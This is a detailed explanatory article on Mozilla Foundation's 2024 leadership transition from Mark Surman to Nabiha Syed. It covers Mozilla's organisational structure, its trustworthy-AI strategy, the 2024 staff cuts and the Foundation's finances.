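# The Mozilla Foundation's change of leadership from Mark Surman to Nabiha Syed

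## How Mozilla is organised and what Mark Surman built at the Foundation

The Mozilla Foundation is the US charity at the head of the group of organisations that makes the Firefox web browser. Mark Surman, a Canadian internet activist, ran its charitable programs as executive director from September 2008. On 1 July 2024 Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer who had led the nonprofit newsroom The Markup, took over that job, and Surman stayed on as president of the whole group. About four months later the Foundation cut roughly 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programs divisions, which had run much of its work on AI. Responsibility for the cuts and closures depends partly on who ran which parts of Mozilla, so its unusual structure needs explaining first.

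### How a charity came to own a browser company

Firefox descends from Netscape Navigator, one of the two big web browsers of the 1990s. In 1998 Netscape published the browser's code under the name Mozilla for anyone to use and change, and a community of volunteers grew up around it. When Netscape's parent company, AOL, scaled back its support, the project needed a new organisation to support it. The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, was set up for this in July 2003 with $2 million in seed funding, according to its *This is who we are*.

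Two years later the Foundation moved Firefox into the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that it wholly owned. A taxable company can sign commercial deals much more freely than a charity can, and the deals were large because search engines pay to be a browser's default. In 2006 Google paid $61.5 million of the $66.8 million that the Foundation and the Corporation took in together. Money from the browser goes to the charity. In its report for 2025, Mozilla still described the companies as generating funds for the Foundation's nonprofit purposes.

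Americans find this arrangement strange, but Europeans less so, as Surman pointed out in an interview, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*. He said that foundations own Lego, Ikea and Bosch, and that the model Mozilla studied most closely was Novo Nordisk, a drug maker whose parent foundation gives large research grants.

In June 2026 the Foundation stopped owning the companies directly. A second charity, Mozilla.org, took over both the companies and the trademarks, according to Mozilla's wiki. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on the change, gives the same date. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board, so it keeps formal control. But Mozilla.org decides how to divide money across the group, and it pays the Foundation an annual operating grant. None of this was in place in 2024, when the Foundation still owned the Corporation directly.

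Mozilla calls the whole group its portfolio. In late 2026 it looks like this:

| Organisation | What it does | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | Philanthropy: grants, fellowships, education, the Mozilla Festival | Nabiha Syed, executive director |
| Mozilla.org | Holds the companies and trademarks, allocates money, sets group strategy | Mark Surman, president |
| Mozilla Corporation | Makes Firefox | Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, chief executive |
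| MZLA | Makes Thunderbird, an email program | Ryan Sipes, chief executive |
| Mozilla Ventures | Invests in start-ups | Mohamed Nanabhay, managing partner |
| Mozilla.ai | Makes open-source AI tools for developers | John Dickerson, chief executive |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Runs a platform for sharing data | EM Lewis-Jong, chief executive |

### Who does what

The four relevant posts are easy to confuse because two people held them all for years. In August 2023 Surman was executive director and president, and Mitchell Baker, a Mozilla leader since its early days, was chief executive and chairwoman.

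The executive director runs the charity's own programs and raises money for them, but has no authority over Firefox. When Mozilla advertised the job that August, it said the director would oversee the Foundation's staff and budget, liaise with the business side, and report to the "Program Board", a subset of the Foundation's directors.

The president works on strategy, new ventures and where money goes across the whole portfolio. Surman took this title in 2022 and held it alongside the directorship for two years. Today, according to Mozilla's page on the new charity, Surman, a chief operating officer and a chief technology officer play a "coordinating role" from a management company that Mozilla.org owns. Mozilla describes the group's parts as operating with "a significant degree of independence".

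The Corporation's chief executive runs the Firefox business, which brings in most of the revenue. The board chair leads the directors, who hire and supervise the executives and don't run programs themselves. Nicole Wong, a former Google lawyer and deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration, chairs the Foundation's board.

The charity's records show that the program committee of the Foundation's board had five members as of 2025, including Surman. This committee appears to be the "Program Board" mentioned in the job advertisement. If it is, Syed reported to a committee that included her predecessor.

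### From web literacy to internet health

Baker announced Surman's appointment on 18 August 2008 in a blog post, *Mark Surman* (2008), which gave his official start date as 22 September. Surman replaced Frank Hecker, who had held the job since 2006 and stayed on at the Foundation. He came from a fellowship at the Shuttleworth Foundation, where he had worked on applying open-source methods to philanthropy. Before that he had run telecentre.org, a $26 million effort to connect community technology centres in more than 30 countries. He had experience building networks but no background in browser engineering, and the Foundation reflected this under his leadership.

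Surman's early programs mostly taught people to use and make the web. They included Open Badges, a system for recognising skills learned online, and Webmaker, a set of tools for building web pages. The Mozilla Festival, a yearly gathering of technologists, activists and artists, began in 2010 and has outlasted nearly all the others.

In late 2015 the Foundation dropped this mix and put all its effort into what Surman called the internet health movement. The archive on Mozilla's *Foundation* wiki page dates the first phase of its strategy from then. The term "internet health" was meant to unite causes that had separate campaigners, such as privacy, openness and digital inclusion. The Foundation worked mainly through an annual Internet Health Report, fellowships and awards for people in the field, and campaigns for better laws and products. Mozilla called this work "movement building", and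 still does.

### Why the Foundation chose AI

In 2018 the Foundation commissioned an evaluation of those three years. The report ran to more than 90 pages, and Surman published its findings late that year. It found that partners valued the fellowships and campaigns, and that the idea of internet health was helping to explain how the issues connected. But the public was very worried about the big platforms, and Mozilla and its allies had "yet to succeed" in tapping that concern. The evaluation concluded that Mozilla had to state "what winning looks like" and then pursue it.

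That argument supports picking a goal, but not AI in particular. The three candidates Surman suggested in the same post were surveillance advertising, gender online and the spread of biometrics. The AI goal came from a recommendation to the board of directors, which Mozilla's archive dates to November 2018. It was clumsily named "better machine decision making".

Surman gave his reasons in March 2019. He said AI was the next wave of computing and would shape the internet, so Mozilla had to weigh in early. He called Mozilla's own AI technology "modest at this point". It had Deep Speech, a speech recognition system, and Common Voice, a public collection of speech recorded by volunteers. Mozilla couldn't yet do much by writing code, but the Foundation could contribute through its existing fellowships, grants and campaigns. Surman was still considering whether Mozilla should act as a watchdog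 over companies, help users question and opt out of automated decisions, or push the industry to open up its software and training data.

Over the following months the Foundation narrowed its focus. Outside experts persuaded it that it could do the most good in consumer technology, and consultations with its community produced two themes, personal control and corporate accountability. The board agreed the new focus that summer, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Update digging deeper on trustworthy AI*, and "trustworthy AI" replaced the earlier phrase. The archive lists this as the second phase.

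### The 2020 paper

On 15 December 2020 Mozilla released *Creating Trustworthy AI*, which Surman wrote with Rebecca Ricks. He called it "more like an action plan" than a piece of research. By then Mozilla was spending more than $20 million a year on movement building, and the paper was to guide that spending.

In the paper, Mozilla Foundation defines AI broadly, to include everything from simple algorithms and automation to complex machine learning, along with the people who maintain the systems. It defines trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and takes account of accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. The term comes from an expert group that advised the European Union. The paper is about consumer products such as social media, search, smart speakers, and lending and hiring platforms. The Foundation leaves police facial recognition and autonomous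 weapons mostly to other groups, reasoning that technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them.

The core is a theory of change, a chain of intermediate results that should lead to a distant goal. Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* gives that goal as "In a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings." Two principles follow, agency and accountability. Agency means that makers should build AI with people's control, privacy and well-being in mind from the start. Accountability means that, because some companies will do harm anyway, somebody has to hold them to account when their systems discriminate, abuse data or put people at risk.

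Getting there takes four changes, and Mozilla Foundation's *Executive Summary* attaches four signs of progress to each:

1. The people who build AI change their norms. Best practices emerge, employers want engineers with training in ethics, a wider range of people takes part in design, and investment grows.
2. Those builders bring out trustworthy products. This needs new building blocks, including new ways to govern data, and investors who will back other business models. It also needs products that show users how they work, and artists and journalists who help people imagine alternatives.
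3. Consumers ask for them. Trustworthy products find new markets, people think harder about what they use, citizens put pressure on companies, and civil society groups take up AI.
4. Governments make and enforce rules. They build up expertise, apply existing laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, get regulators access to company data, and buy trustworthy AI themselves.

The steps depend on one another. Engineers who want to work differently need products to work on, and those products need buyers. According to the paper, consumer demand alone won't shift market incentives enough, so the law is needed too.

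The model for all this is the browser war of the early 2000s, in which Mozilla took part. Regulators restrained Microsoft, open-source developers built Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and consumers switched. It's an appealing precedent, but it is weakest on the first problem the paper lists. Only a handful of giants have the resources to build AI, whereas a charity with a couple of million dollars could finish a browser.

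None of the sixteen signs of progress has a number or a date, either. The evaluation had called for a clear statement of what winning would mean, and signs such as "best practices emerge" don't provide one. The Foundation set annual objectives separately, and in 2021, the third phase in the archive, it narrowed its work to three areas: testing practices for AI transparency so that builders and policymakers would adopt them, supporting people already working to reduce bias in AI, and backing fairer ways of governing data. The last area, data stewardship, included data trusts and data co-ops, in which people pool control of their data.

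### The Foundation in August 2023

When Mozilla began looking for a new executive director, the Foundation had about 100 staff and a $30 million budget. It had two divisions, supported by an operations team.

Global Programs gave out money, brought people together and did research. One of its projects paid professors to teach young computer scientists how to tackle bias in AI. This kind of work goes back to the Responsible Computing Challenge of 2018, which aimed to add ethics to computing courses. By 2019 Mozilla and partners such as the philanthropic group Omidyar had backed it with $3.5 million, and by 2020 Mozilla was supporting new undergraduate curricula at 17 US universities.

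Global Advocacy ran public campaigns. Its best-known AI target was YouTube's recommendation system, which picks the next video. The division mobilised tens of thousands of people to show how the system spread misinformation. On its history page, the Foundation credits its research with "meaningful changes" at YouTube, TikTok and Tinder and in EU legislation, though this is its own assessment.

The work of both divisions fits the 2020 paper, with the teaching grants under its first step and the YouTube campaign under its third. Both divisions closed in late 2024.

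### Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai

In the paper's conclusion, Mozilla Foundation also hinted that the charity would not be enough. It wrote that the most important thing Mozilla could do was to demonstrate what trustworthy AI products look like in action, which grants and campaigns don't do. From mid-2021, according to Mozilla's later strategy (Mozilla, 2025), its leaders planned an expansion beyond the Foundation and the Corporation, and Surman led it.

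Mozilla Ventures came first, launching on 2 November 2022 with a full roll-out in early 2023. The fund would start with $35 million for young companies whose products advance values such as privacy and transparency and could also make money, according to its launch notice, *Mozilla launches first-of-its-kind venture fund to fuel responsible tech companies, products* (2022). Nanabhay, a former Al Jazeera executive and Foundation board member, took charge. Of the first three investments, only Secure AI Labs, which protects patient data in medical research, was an AI company in any strong sense. The others were Block Party, a tool against online harassment, and heylogin, a password manager.

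Mozilla launched Mozilla.ai on 22 March 2023 with an initial $30 million. Moez Draief, a former academic and industry chief scientist, was its first managing director. Mozilla's announcement, *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), carries the March date, and Surman and Draief (2023) made the case for the company in Fortune the same day, in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*. The interviewer for MIT Sloan Management Review mistakenly dates the launch to January 2024. In the announcement, Surman named two initial projects. The first was tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, and the second, which turned the YouTube campaign into a product plan, was recommendation systems that don't misinform people.

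Together the two commitments came to $65 million, more than twice the charity's annual budget at the time. The comparison is rough because these were initial investments, not yearly spending, but it gives a fair idea of where Surman's attention was going before the search for his successor began.

### Surman's case for open-source AI

Surman's definition of trustworthy AI has changed little since 2019. In the MIT Sloan interview, he said it has two elements, human agency and accountability. Human agency means that users should have choice and transparency, and that the system should help them reach their goals instead of steering them toward the company's. Accountability means that people can diagnose what went wrong and it's clear who is responsible.

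Surman now puts more weight on open source AI, whose code and models anyone may inspect, use and change. In 2019 he treated it as one option among several, but in the interview he called it "essential for preventing centralized control and fostering genuine competition". He worries that if a few companies own the building blocks, everyone else will have to accept their terms, much as web users once had to accept Microsoft's. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) extended the argument to countries, with Canada and the EU as "middle powers" building an alternative that a handful of labs don't control.

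The argument is stronger on agency than on accountability. Outsiders can examine a model they can download, which helps them diagnose problems. But once anyone can modify and deploy a model, there may be no single company to hold to account when it does harm. In the 2020 paper, holding companies to account was largely the job of regulators and the campaigners who pressed them.

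## How the leadership changed between 2023 and 2026

When Mozilla began looking for a new executive director in August 2023, Surman and Baker held all its top posts. By the end of 2025, five people held those posts, and Baker had left.

| Post | August 2023 | July 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive director of the Foundation | Surman | Syed | Syed |
| President | Surman | Surman | Surman |
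| Chair of the Foundation's board | Baker | Baker | Nicole Wong |
| Chief executive of the Corporation | Baker | Laura Chambers (interim) | Anthony Enzor-DeMeo |
| Chief technology officer for the whole group | None | None | Raffi Krikorian |

### The search for a director, and Baker's step back

Surman had been running the charity's programs while also setting up a venture fund and an AI company. From 2024 he was to work full time on expanding the group, so somebody else had to take over the programs. In Mozilla's announcement of the search for a new director, he said the appointment would let it "double down on the movement-building side". Mozilla wanted an established leader on technology issues who could mobilise people and raise money, but who didn't need to be an engineer.

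The board changed during the nine-month search for Surman's successor. The directors who joined in December 2023 included Alondra Nelson, who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Surman told Fortune (2023) that the Foundation had looked for expertise in AI and experience with the communities it will affect.

Baker stepped down as the Corporation's chief executive on 8 February 2024. She wrote in a Mozilla post that she had been leading the business while also overseeing Mozilla's wider mission, and that both "need dedicated full-time leadership". Her reasoning was much the same as Surman's.

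Chambers, who took over, had been on the board for three years and had worked at Airbnb, PayPal and eBay. Her two goals were to settle the Corporation's strategy and to improve its core products, especially Firefox. Firefox's share of the browser market had fallen from more than 30% to low single digits, according to Brady (2024), in *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy*. The Corporation also laid off about 60 people that month, separately from the Foundation's own layoffs later in the year.

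Baker wrote that she was returning to her post as executive chairwoman of the Corporation, which she had held for many years, and would represent Mozilla more in public. Brady, however, reported in Fortune that she was stepping down to focus on AI and internet safety as chair of the Foundation. Baker did chair the Foundation until 2025, but her own account better describes what changed, and Surman also listed her as the Corporation's executive chair that May.

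### Nabiha Syed's background and first brief

The Foundation announced Syed's appointment on 15 May 2024, and she started on 1 July. Some accounts date her start to the announcement, but Surman gave the July date in his post for the Mozilla Foundation that month, as does a résumé published by DirectWomen (2024), a group that helps women lawyers onto company boards. The difference matters for judging the layoffs that autumn, because the wrong date puts Syed in charge for almost six months before them instead of four.

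As a lawyer, Syed worked in private practice, held a First Amendment fellowship at the New York Times, and led libel and newsgathering matters at BuzzFeed. Her work there included successfully defending the lawsuits over BuzzFeed's publication of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Donald Trump and Russia.

The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology and its effects, first hired Syed as general counsel. After its founders fell out publicly, the main investor promoted her to chief executive, and she launched the newsroom six months after joining. According to her résumé, she built it from nothing to 30 employees, raised $32 million, negotiated its labour contract and oversaw its takeover by CalMatters, another nonprofit newsroom, in 2024. Mozilla says that Congress referred to The Markup's approach 21 times and that it inspired dozens of class action lawsuits.

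Syed's background was unusual for the job. She had run an organisation about a third the size of the Foundation, and she had spent more of her career exposing powerful institutions, or defending people who did, than awarding grants or building software. She told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that the common thread was "how technology can uplift or stifle human agency". On that point she fit the Foundation closely, since agency is one of the two principles in its 2020 paper. She also said that people can "dream, build, and demand" technology that serves everyone, and that Mozilla was the place to do it.

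Surman wrote that her first task would be to "supercharge" the Foundation's work on trustworthy AI. He set three priorities:

- working with other public interest organisations to change the way people talk about AI
- creating and funding data sets, tools and research that are open source and driven by communities
- building up a worldwide community of people who want to make responsible technology

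None of the three is a campaign against a particular company, although the YouTube campaign was the Foundation's best-known AI work. Syed's brief allowed for campaigns. She took responsibility for all of Mozilla's philanthropic and advocacy programs and for raising the money behind them, and the Foundation said in its press release that it was rapidly expanding its campaigning, grants and research.

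### New chairs and a new chief executive

On 19 February 2025, Surman announced that Baker was leaving the boards of the Foundation and the Corporation. In his post for Mozilla (2025), he thanked her at length but gave no specific reason for her exit. He presented it as part of a leadership renewal under way since 2022, and said that 40% of board members were new since then. The general reason he gave was that Mozilla faced "major headwinds" in its finances and impact, and needed to build up privacy-respecting advertising, open source AI and online fundraising, as well as strengthen Firefox.

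Wong, who had been on the Foundation's board for eight years, became its chair. Kerry Cooper, a former executive at Walmart.com and the shoe company Rothy's, became chair of the Corporation, and Krikorian became chair of Mozilla.ai.

Surman also created a Leadership Council, with himself as chair and the heads of the Foundation and Mozilla's companies as members. Its original purpose was coordination. It now meets monthly, and Mozilla says its tasks now also include "critical decisions on major initiatives, resource allocation and risk management". Syed therefore has a say in decisions about the whole group, but she is the only one of the council's nine members who runs grants and fellowships.

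Krikorian became the first chief technology officer for the whole group on 29 September 2025, reporting to Surman. He had been a Foundation director since 2023 and had earlier worked at Twitter, Uber and the Democratic National Committee. His job is to lead Mozilla's work on trustworthy and open source AI. In Mozilla's announcement (2025), he argued that the world needed working alternatives as well as "critiques on how AI is being built."

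The Corporation took longer than planned to find a permanent chief executive. Chambers was supposed to serve until the end of 2024, and she told Brady that she didn't want the permanent job because she was moving back to Australia. She stayed until 16 December 2025, when Mozilla named Enzor-DeMeo, the general manager of Firefox, as chief executive. He had joined in 2024 after product jobs at Roofstock (rental homes), Better (mortgages) and Wayfair (furniture). Mozilla (2025) said that trust in big technology companies was eroding, and that he would make the Corporation the world's most trusted software company and return Firefox to growth.

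Chambers returned to the Corporation's board, where Surman also has a seat. Surman is president of the whole Mozilla group, although Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025) describes him as the company's president.

In late November 2026 Mozilla's leadership page still listed Surman, Syed, Enzor-DeMeo and Krikorian in these posts, with Amy Keating as chief operating officer for the group. A Foundation job advertisement from the same month, reproduced in Jobmeerkat's *Chief of Staff to the CEO* (2026), refers to a "CEO". The leadership page lists Syed as executive director, so "CEO" is probably loose wording and not a new post.

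### What Surman does as president

In May 2024 Surman described his full-time job as looking after the "growth, cohesion and sustainability" of the portfolio. He would work with Baker and the boards on a plan for Mozilla's role in AI, and support the heads of Mozilla.ai and Mozilla Ventures as well as Linda Griffin, the new head of public policy. Syed ran the public campaigns, so policy and campaigns, which look alike from outside, came under different leaders.

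Mozilla completed the plan, a portfolio strategy for 2026 to 2028, in June 2025. It divides Mozilla's transformation into three phases (Mozilla, 2025). The first, in 2022 and 2023, was expansion into new ventures. The second, in 2024 and 2025, was for bringing in "A LOT of new senior leaders" and building a structure to fund and coordinate the group. From 2026, Mozilla is supposed to ship new products. By this account, the leadership changes were a stage in a transformation planned since 2021.

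Mozilla aims to do for AI what it did for the web, a comparison with the browser war, which was also the model for the 2020 paper. In a November 2025 post (Mozilla, 2025), Surman wrote that Firefox had cut Microsoft Internet Explorer's market share from 95% to 55% in a few years. Mozilla now wants to make open source the norm in AI and to build popular products that give people more control.

The work falls into three areas. Mozilla.ai makes open source tools for developers. Firefox and Thunderbird are to offer AI features that people can trust. The Foundation works on public interest technology, meaning technology that communities need and the market won't build.

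Mozilla measures all this against a "double bottom line" of mission and money, where "mission" means the principles in the Mozilla Manifesto.

| | Target for 2026 to 2028 | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Every operating organisation has a flagship AI offering that advances the Manifesto, and tracks its impact | 40% |
| Mission | All products and programs document how they aim to advance the Manifesto | 0% |
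| Mission | The community of contributors grows 10% a year | No baseline yet |
| Money | Revenue from sources other than search grows 20% a year | About $90 million |
| Money | At least three organisations each earn over $25 million a year from outside | One |
| Money | Royalties and dividends to Mozilla.org grow 10% a year | $24 million |

Three years of 20% growth would turn $90 million into about $156 million. Mozilla would still depend heavily on search unless search revenue fell, since search brings in 80% or 85% of its revenue (the strategy contains both figures).

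These targets are much firmer than the signs of progress in the 2020 paper, which had no numbers. The revenue targets are harder to manipulate than the main mission target, which counts whether each organisation has an AI offering. Each organisation also tracks its own impact, so Mozilla could hit the mission target without AI getting any better for most people.

Mozilla describes itself as slow, with a mixed record of turning ideas into results. It also warns that its strategy would be obsolete if big technology companies and China stopped releasing open models and no public ones emerged.

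The strategy also has specific plans for Syed's organisation. Mozilla wrote that much of the Foundation's work had focused on the "downsides and risks of technology", and that resources had to shift toward building AI that serves the public. It wanted to reposition the Foundation as a steward of public AI infrastructure because people saw it as an advocacy group, although its advocacy division had already closed by then.

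### The case for two jobs

Mozilla's main argument for splitting Surman's old job is that running a charity with about 100 staff and building up a group of companies around it are each full-time jobs. The nine-month search and the size of the new investments make that easy to believe.

There is a second argument, which Mozilla didn't make in its announcements. As president, Surman decides how to divide money between Mozilla's organisations, and whoever does that shouldn't also run one of them. Separating the roles only works, though, if the director can disagree with the president.

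### Objections to the new leadership

Some outsiders complained that executives from consumer technology firms were taking over Mozilla. The complaint has some merit at the Corporation, where Chambers, Cooper and Enzor-DeMeo all came from such firms, as did John Solomon, the marketing chief who joined in late 2025 after working at Apple and Beats. In the president's team, Krikorian and Keating are both former Twitter executives.

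The complaint does not fit the Foundation well. Syed came from law and journalism. Wong had worked at Google and Twitter, but the Foundation's other directors in July 2026 included an academic, a development consultant and an executive at a refugee charity. Surman answered in a February 2025 post that Mozilla's "secret sauce" would be leaders who combine experience of business, technology and the public interest.

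However, the Corporation's executives had some influence on the Foundation's position. Mozilla credits the Corporation's head of finance with a key role in the restructuring that created Mozilla.org, which now pays the Foundation's annual grant.

Syed's independence from Surman is more doubtful, because he had a formal role in choosing his successor and then in judging her work. The "Program Board" in the 2023 job advertisement is the program committee, whose five members were Keating, Wong, Helen Turvey, Zain Habboo and Surman. According to *Board*, a page on Mozilla's wiki, the committee helps set the Foundation's yearly goals, approves its budget and is responsible for "selecting, supporting and evaluating" the executive director.

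Mozilla had considered a different line-up for the committee. A 2023 slide, available as a copy on another website, listed four directors, with one more to come, and Surman wasn't among them (Mozilla Foundation, 2023). He was still executive director, so it made sense to keep him off the committee that evaluated him, but it is less clear why he should then join the one that would evaluate Syed.

Surman and Syed both had other connections to the committee. Turvey leads the Shuttleworth Foundation, which gave Surman a fellowship before he came to Mozilla. Wong's biography on Mozilla's site lists a seat on the board of The Markup, so Syed may also have had an ally on the committee.

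The replies on record are fair but indirect, and they don't settle the matter. Surman joined the Foundation's board in April 2021, according to Mozilla (2021), so he didn't get the seat in order to oversee Syed. He was one of five on the committee, and in May 2024 he publicly gave her responsibility for all the charity's programs. But he had run the Foundation for 15 years and knew it far better than the other members did, and it is difficult for a new director to drop a predecessor's projects while he helps evaluate her.

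Since June 2026 Surman's influence has come more from money, because he is president of Mozilla.org, which funds the Foundation. He answers to a board of nine directors, which limits his power there. Five of them, a majority, also sit on the Foundation's board, which oversees Syed and has only one other member, Surman.

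## The 2024 staff cuts and the competing accounts of them

On 30 October 2024, four months after taking over, Syed told staff by email that the advocacy and global programs divisions were "no longer a part of our structure". TechCrunch reported the email on 5 November, and Mozilla then confirmed the layoffs in statements to other outlets. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice president of communications, said the cut affected about 30% of the team (Darmody, 2024, *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*).

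Mozilla's leaders described the cuts as a refocusing and said advocacy would continue in some other form. Critics thought Mozilla was abandoning work that few other organisations could do. The two sides also disagreed about whether Mozilla was short of money. It isn't clear how much of the decision was Syed's.

### How many people lost their jobs

Borrman refused to say how many people were laid off. Much of the press reported 36, which SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla's open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) calculated from The Register's reported headcount of about 120. TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work* also arrived at 36, but from a headcount of "up to 120", which would make 36 the maximum.

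Other headcounts imply fewer job losses. The Foundation had about 100 staff when it advertised Syed's job in August 2023, and 30% of that is 30 people. In its tax filing for 2023, Mozilla reported only 66 employees at the Foundation, which would mean about 20 job losses. That is probably too low, because the 66 may leave out "contract employees", for whom the Foundation paid an outside firm $1.74 million that year. At $100,000 each, though, that payment would cover only about 17 people, which would leave the total well below 120. The cuts most likely eliminated 30 to 36 jobs.

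### The case that Mozilla was refocusing

Syed wrote in her email that the times required "laser focus" and that the Foundation sometimes had to part with "excellent work" because "it won't get us to the next peak". She added that "lofty goals demand hard choices". Borrman's statement similarly referred to agility and impact.

Despite the corporate language, the Foundation had a reasonable argument that it was doing more than a hundred people could do well. In its 2023 filing, it listed research and commentary on AI policy, training data, synthetic content, consumer privacy and the integrity of information on big platforms. It was also running a privacy campaign, petitions and a festival, and supporting fellows who worked on AI and climate justice, ethics or art.

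The Foundation spent $39.8 million in 2023, and the grants to outsiders recorded in its filing come to about $6 million. Some of the rest may have paid fellows and outside researchers, so the difference isn't a measure of waste. But a new director could fairly ask whether the Foundation needed two large divisions to do this work.

AI had also changed since the Foundation chose it as its focus in 2019. The Foundation was then mostly concerned with systems that recommend, rank and sort, but by 2024 generative AI was widespread. Briefly's *Nabiha Syed remakes Mozilla Foundation in AI, Trump era*, a summary of Syed's later interview with The Register, quotes her as saying that "AI slop" and surveillance capitalism meant going back to first principles and asking why people care about the open internet at all.

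Engadget updated *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024) on the afternoon of 5 November with a further comment from Borrman, who said the restructuring "has not dropped advocacy". He called advocacy "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and said Mozilla was revisiting its approach. In 2026 Mozilla still listed advocacy first, ahead of education, funding and innovation, when it told potential donors how the Foundation works. An appeal for donations isn't strong evidence of what an organisation does, but this one does show that Mozilla hadn't disowned advocacy.

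Surman went further in February 2025, writing in an email quoted in Tech Brew's *Mozilla president discusses the future of open-source AI and advocacy under Trump* that "this restructuring hasn't affected Mozilla's mission at all". He described the mission as pushing for a positive and transparent future that puts people first, which is so broad that it is hard to see how any layoff could affect it. In the interview that followed, he said that Mozilla had been a browser company and "an advocacy organization at its heart", and was now becoming one that hired AI talent, invested in AI start-ups and experimented with AI in Firefox. He called this "a dramatic evolution rather than a shift", but advocacy is plainly less central to Mozilla than it used to be.

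Some outsiders liked the new direction. *Reclaim the internet*, a blog post about the rebranding, welcomed Mozilla's promise to back other people's projects and argued that this was the role that suited it best, as long as the public held it to its word. That is a good argument for refocusing, but it makes the cuts harder to justify, because Global Programs was the division that did this work.

### The case that Mozilla gave up something rare

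Some of the criticism went further than the quoted parts of Syed's email support. OSnews' *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of its employees* concluded that Mozilla would no longer advocate for an open web or privacy. Quinn, in *Mozilla Foundation Axes Staff, Halting Advocacy Efforts*, wrote that the Foundation had told its remaining workforce it would take no further part in advocacy. Syed closed the advocacy division, but an organisation can campaign without one.

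The Foundation needs staff to campaign, though. Borrman's statements promised a new approach but gave no budget, team or date for it. Meanwhile, the Foundation was dismissing people who knew how to run a petition, recruit volunteers for a study of a company's algorithm and get the results in front of regulators. Ashley Boyd, who led Global Advocacy, had been in charge of this work since January 2017. If the Foundation later changed its mind, it would have to rebuild the team from scratch.

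The Foundation was also unusually independent. It campaigned against YouTube, which Google owns, even though Google's payments for search traffic in Firefox were the Mozilla group's largest source of income. It could do this because the money came through the Corporation as commercial revenue, not as a grant that Google could decline to renew. The Foundation also had a famous name and a large public following, which most campaign groups lack.

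As an example of continuing advocacy, Surman told Tech Brew that he wanted to see money going to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab, and to the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that supports AI research. This may be good advocacy, but it promotes open-source AI, the technology on which Mozilla.ai is trying to build a business. His example includes nothing like the petitions and open letters the Foundation used in 2023 to ask big platforms to be more transparent. That work served people who used those platforms, whether or not they used Mozilla products.

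How large was the loss? Mozilla's finance and operations chiefs, Muhlheim and Plohman, in *Financing an Open Internet*, divided the Foundation's $26 million of program spending in 2023 as follows:

| Program area | Spending | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership development | $17.2 million | Grantmaking, fellows and awards |
| Movement building | $6.2 million | Campaigns and the Mozilla Festival |
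| Agenda-setting | $2.6 million | Research and bringing it to the public |

These areas don't match the two divisions exactly, but campaigns and the festival together accounted for $6.2 million, so campaigns probably made up well under a quarter of program spending. Global Programs was almost certainly the larger division, but its closure got much less press attention than the advocacy division's.

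The critics in the press had not worked in the divisions or received their grants, and OSnews, for one, was already convinced that Mozilla was in steady decline. The Foundation's own record of campaigns is better evidence of the loss, and it supports the critics' view that Mozilla gave up something valuable. However, they were wrong to conclude that Mozilla had renounced advocacy.

### Was it strategy or money?

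Borrman explained the cuts without mentioning a shortage of money. In February 2025, however, Surman acknowledged that Mozilla faced financial "headwinds", and in the same post Mozilla tied its "impact and survival" partly to finding new sources of revenue. He was writing about the whole group, and the trouble he had in mind was largely the Corporation's. The Foundation's finances need a separate look. These are the figures from Mozilla's tax filings for the charity, in millions of dollars:

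| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations and grants received | 9.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Program income, mostly royalties from Mozilla's companies | 20.2 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 23.9 |
| Investment income | 0.5 | 20.9 | 37.6 | 6.8 |
| Total revenue | 30.7 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 37.2 |
| Total expenses | 23.3 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Surplus or deficit | +7.3 | +19.5 | +24.8 | −4.0 |
| Surplus or deficit without investment income | +6.8 | −1.4 | −12.8 | −10.9 |
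| Net assets at year end | 74.5 | 89.4 | 118.0 | 117.5 |

Volatile investment income explains nearly all of the swing from a $24.8 million surplus to a $4 million deficit. But between 2021 and 2024 the Foundation's spending rose by 77%, while its income from everything except investments stayed at about $30 million. In Surman's last years as director, the Foundation's budget grew beyond what its regular income could support.

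The Foundation's investment income in 2022 was $20.9 million, more than a fifth of its total assets, which were under $100 million. According to Muhlheim and Plohman, Mozilla kept its reserves entirely in safe fixed-income securities until the end of that year, and such securities don't return 20%. Much of the money was probably dividends from Mozilla's own companies. If so, the Foundation depended on the Corporation even more than the royalties suggest. The Corporation's earnings fell substantially in 2023, as income from search partners and display advertising declined and it spent more on new products.

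Donations weren't filling the gap. They had fallen every year since 2021, and in 2024 they were less than half of the $14 million the Foundation received in 2018.

The Foundation's salary bill in 2024, executives included, was $14.6 million. If the layoffs cut that by 30 percent, they would save about $4.4 million a year, which is close to the 2024 deficit. The match may be a coincidence. The people who left may have earned more or less than average, some may have been on an outside firm's payroll, and the deficit may include the cost of severance. But a director who wanted to roughly balance the budget would have chosen a cut of about this size.

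However, the Foundation was not going broke, since its net assets would have covered nearly three years of spending and barely fell in 2024. Muhlheim and Plohman called its financial outlook under Syed "strong" and said grassroots fundraising was growing. As the Foundation's treasurer, Angela Plohman was well placed to know, though a treasurer is unlikely to sound gloomy in a public financial report. Mozilla's report for 2025, *Investing in a rebel alliance* (2025), put the whole group's reserves at about $1.4 billion, with no debt. The Foundation's spending in 2024 was about 3% of that.

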